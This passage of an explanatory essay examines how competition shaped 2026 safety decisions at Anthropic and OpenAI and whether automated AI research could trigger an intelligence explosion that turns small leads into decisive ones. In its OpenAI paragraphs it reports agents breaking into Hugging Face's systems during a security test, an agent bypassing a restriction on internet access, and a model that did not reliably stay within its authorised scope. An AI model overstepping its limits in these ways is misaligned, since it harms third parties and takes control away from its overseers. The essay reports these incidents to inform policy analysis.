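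In 2026 two companies made opposite decisions under this pressure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's change is the clearest case so far of a company giving up a safety commitment because of its rivals, and Anthropic had presented itself as unusually careful. The new condition, a significant lead, may also be hard to meet. If the typical model leads public tests for seven weeks, a company will seldom have a lead it would call significant, though unreleased models could make its actual lead longer. The change does not show that Anthropic became less careful in practice, because a company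 can change a rule without ever facing the situation the rule was for.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in another training run bypassed a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and their use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

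These decisions count against the view that competition prevents any company from stopping. But the first pause gave up little ground. On Epoch's trend, the frontier advances about half a point in two weeks, which is too little for the index to detect reliably. A six-month pause would put a company 7 points behind, nearly the present gap between closed and open models. OpenAI also had other reasons to stop. An agent that attacks other companies exposes its maker to lawsuits and regulators, and few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions. The shelved release therefore supports Cowen's and Boudry's point that competition can punish unsafe products. It is weaker evidence that competition punishes harms that nobody notices or that fall on people who are not customers.

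The September pause is a better test, because OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. In early October 2026, nobody could yet say whether rivals had taken its customers during the pause.

Neither company's decision is strictly an example of selection, in which cautious firms would shrink and careless ones would grow. Anthropic acted on a forecast of what competition would do to it, as Bostrom had expected rival powers to do. Two companies are also too few to separate the effect of competitive pressure from that of other differences between them.

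Many people in the industry think companies cannot solve the problem alone. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A company that could slow down without losing its place would have less need of such an agreement.

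### Could automated research end the competition?

According to the same letter, AI companies are close to fully automating their research. If they are, the close competition since 2024 may be temporary. One laboratory could pull far ahead, as in the fast takeoff that once made selection seem irrelevant. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* described how this could happen quickly. AI systems would find better algorithms that run on existing chips, so nobody would have to wait for new factories.

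Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the current version of which dates from 15 September, ask whether such a process could sustain itself. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. It occurs if

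return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, a measure of how strongly one quantity responds to another. The product plays much the same part as k, the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the terms as follows:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while the inputs to research have also roughly tripled.
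- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, measured in points on Epoch's index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The effect of capability on research is almost unknown. To bring the product to 1 it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

For the loop to be strong enough, a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the gain in productivity between them would have to be about twelvefold. Anthropic's staff have reported that a recent model makes them about four times as productive, which over 16 points is about 9% a point. The authors think that even this is probably too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough.

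The conclusion is sensitive to the first term. Chan, Winter and colleagues, whose own paper appeared two weeks later, use historical estimates of the return to research that run from about 1.2 to 1.9, according to Dong Jing's report on that paper for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If these estimates measure the same thing, they change the product considerably:

| Return to research | Product if AI has doubled researchers' productivity | Product if AI has quadrupled it |
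|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.07 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. But each disputed quantity is uncertain by a factor of about two, which is enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of capability on research to keep rising. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

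### What could stall the acceleration

An acceleration might start and then stall. If training a model has two stages of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them, even making that stage free would only halve the total cost. Computing power could also be a limit, since some algorithms help only at large scale. In one extreme version of the model, capability is the smaller of algorithmic quality and computing power, multiplied by computing power. With computing power fixed at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing.

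Progress may also be confined to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A company could then be far ahead at optimising algorithms without having much more power over the rest of the world. Politics may also intervene. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that collapsed in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

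The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a direct test of automated research, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. The models made only small contributions, but the record was already highly optimised, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

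### When a small lead becomes a large one

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, puts more weight on the possibility that the loop is strong. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior scientists at AI companies, among them Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, 2026). Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

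The paper's argument relies on the fact that AI systems can be copied. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. If an AI matched the best of them, a leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions more researchers. Dong reports the paper's estimate that, if research were fully automated and its returns stayed in the historical range, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this.

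The paper's most important claim for selection arguments is that such an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one behind the other, and neither learns from its rival. Once both are progressing at ten times the present rate, the same delay represents ten times as much progress. A laboratory seven weeks behind would trail by 16 months of progress at today's pace, and one four months behind by more than three years. On Epoch's trend, 16 months of progress is about 19 points, more than twice the present gap between closed and open models.

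Much would therefore depend on whether the followers could learn from the leader, as in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Open models have so far stayed within months of the frontier partly because knowledge spreads between companies. Developers publish methods, staff change jobs, and a company can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* includes an article on whether distillation lets such companies compete. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal research would prevent others from distilling that model and would also remove it from selection by users.

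Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies, consider limiting how fast capabilities may grow, and prepare international agreements so that states can slow down without fear of falling behind. These measures are relevant both to a singleton that forms by accident and to a race that nobody can leave. Chan and colleagues also warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict between states.

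If the acceleration instead spread through the industry, competition would continue, but faster. If every laboratory moved ten times as fast, a model that now leads for seven weeks would lead for about five days. Few customers could compare models at that pace, so most would probably let AI systems choose for them. People would then lose much of the control over selection that Boudry and Friederich compared to a breeder's.
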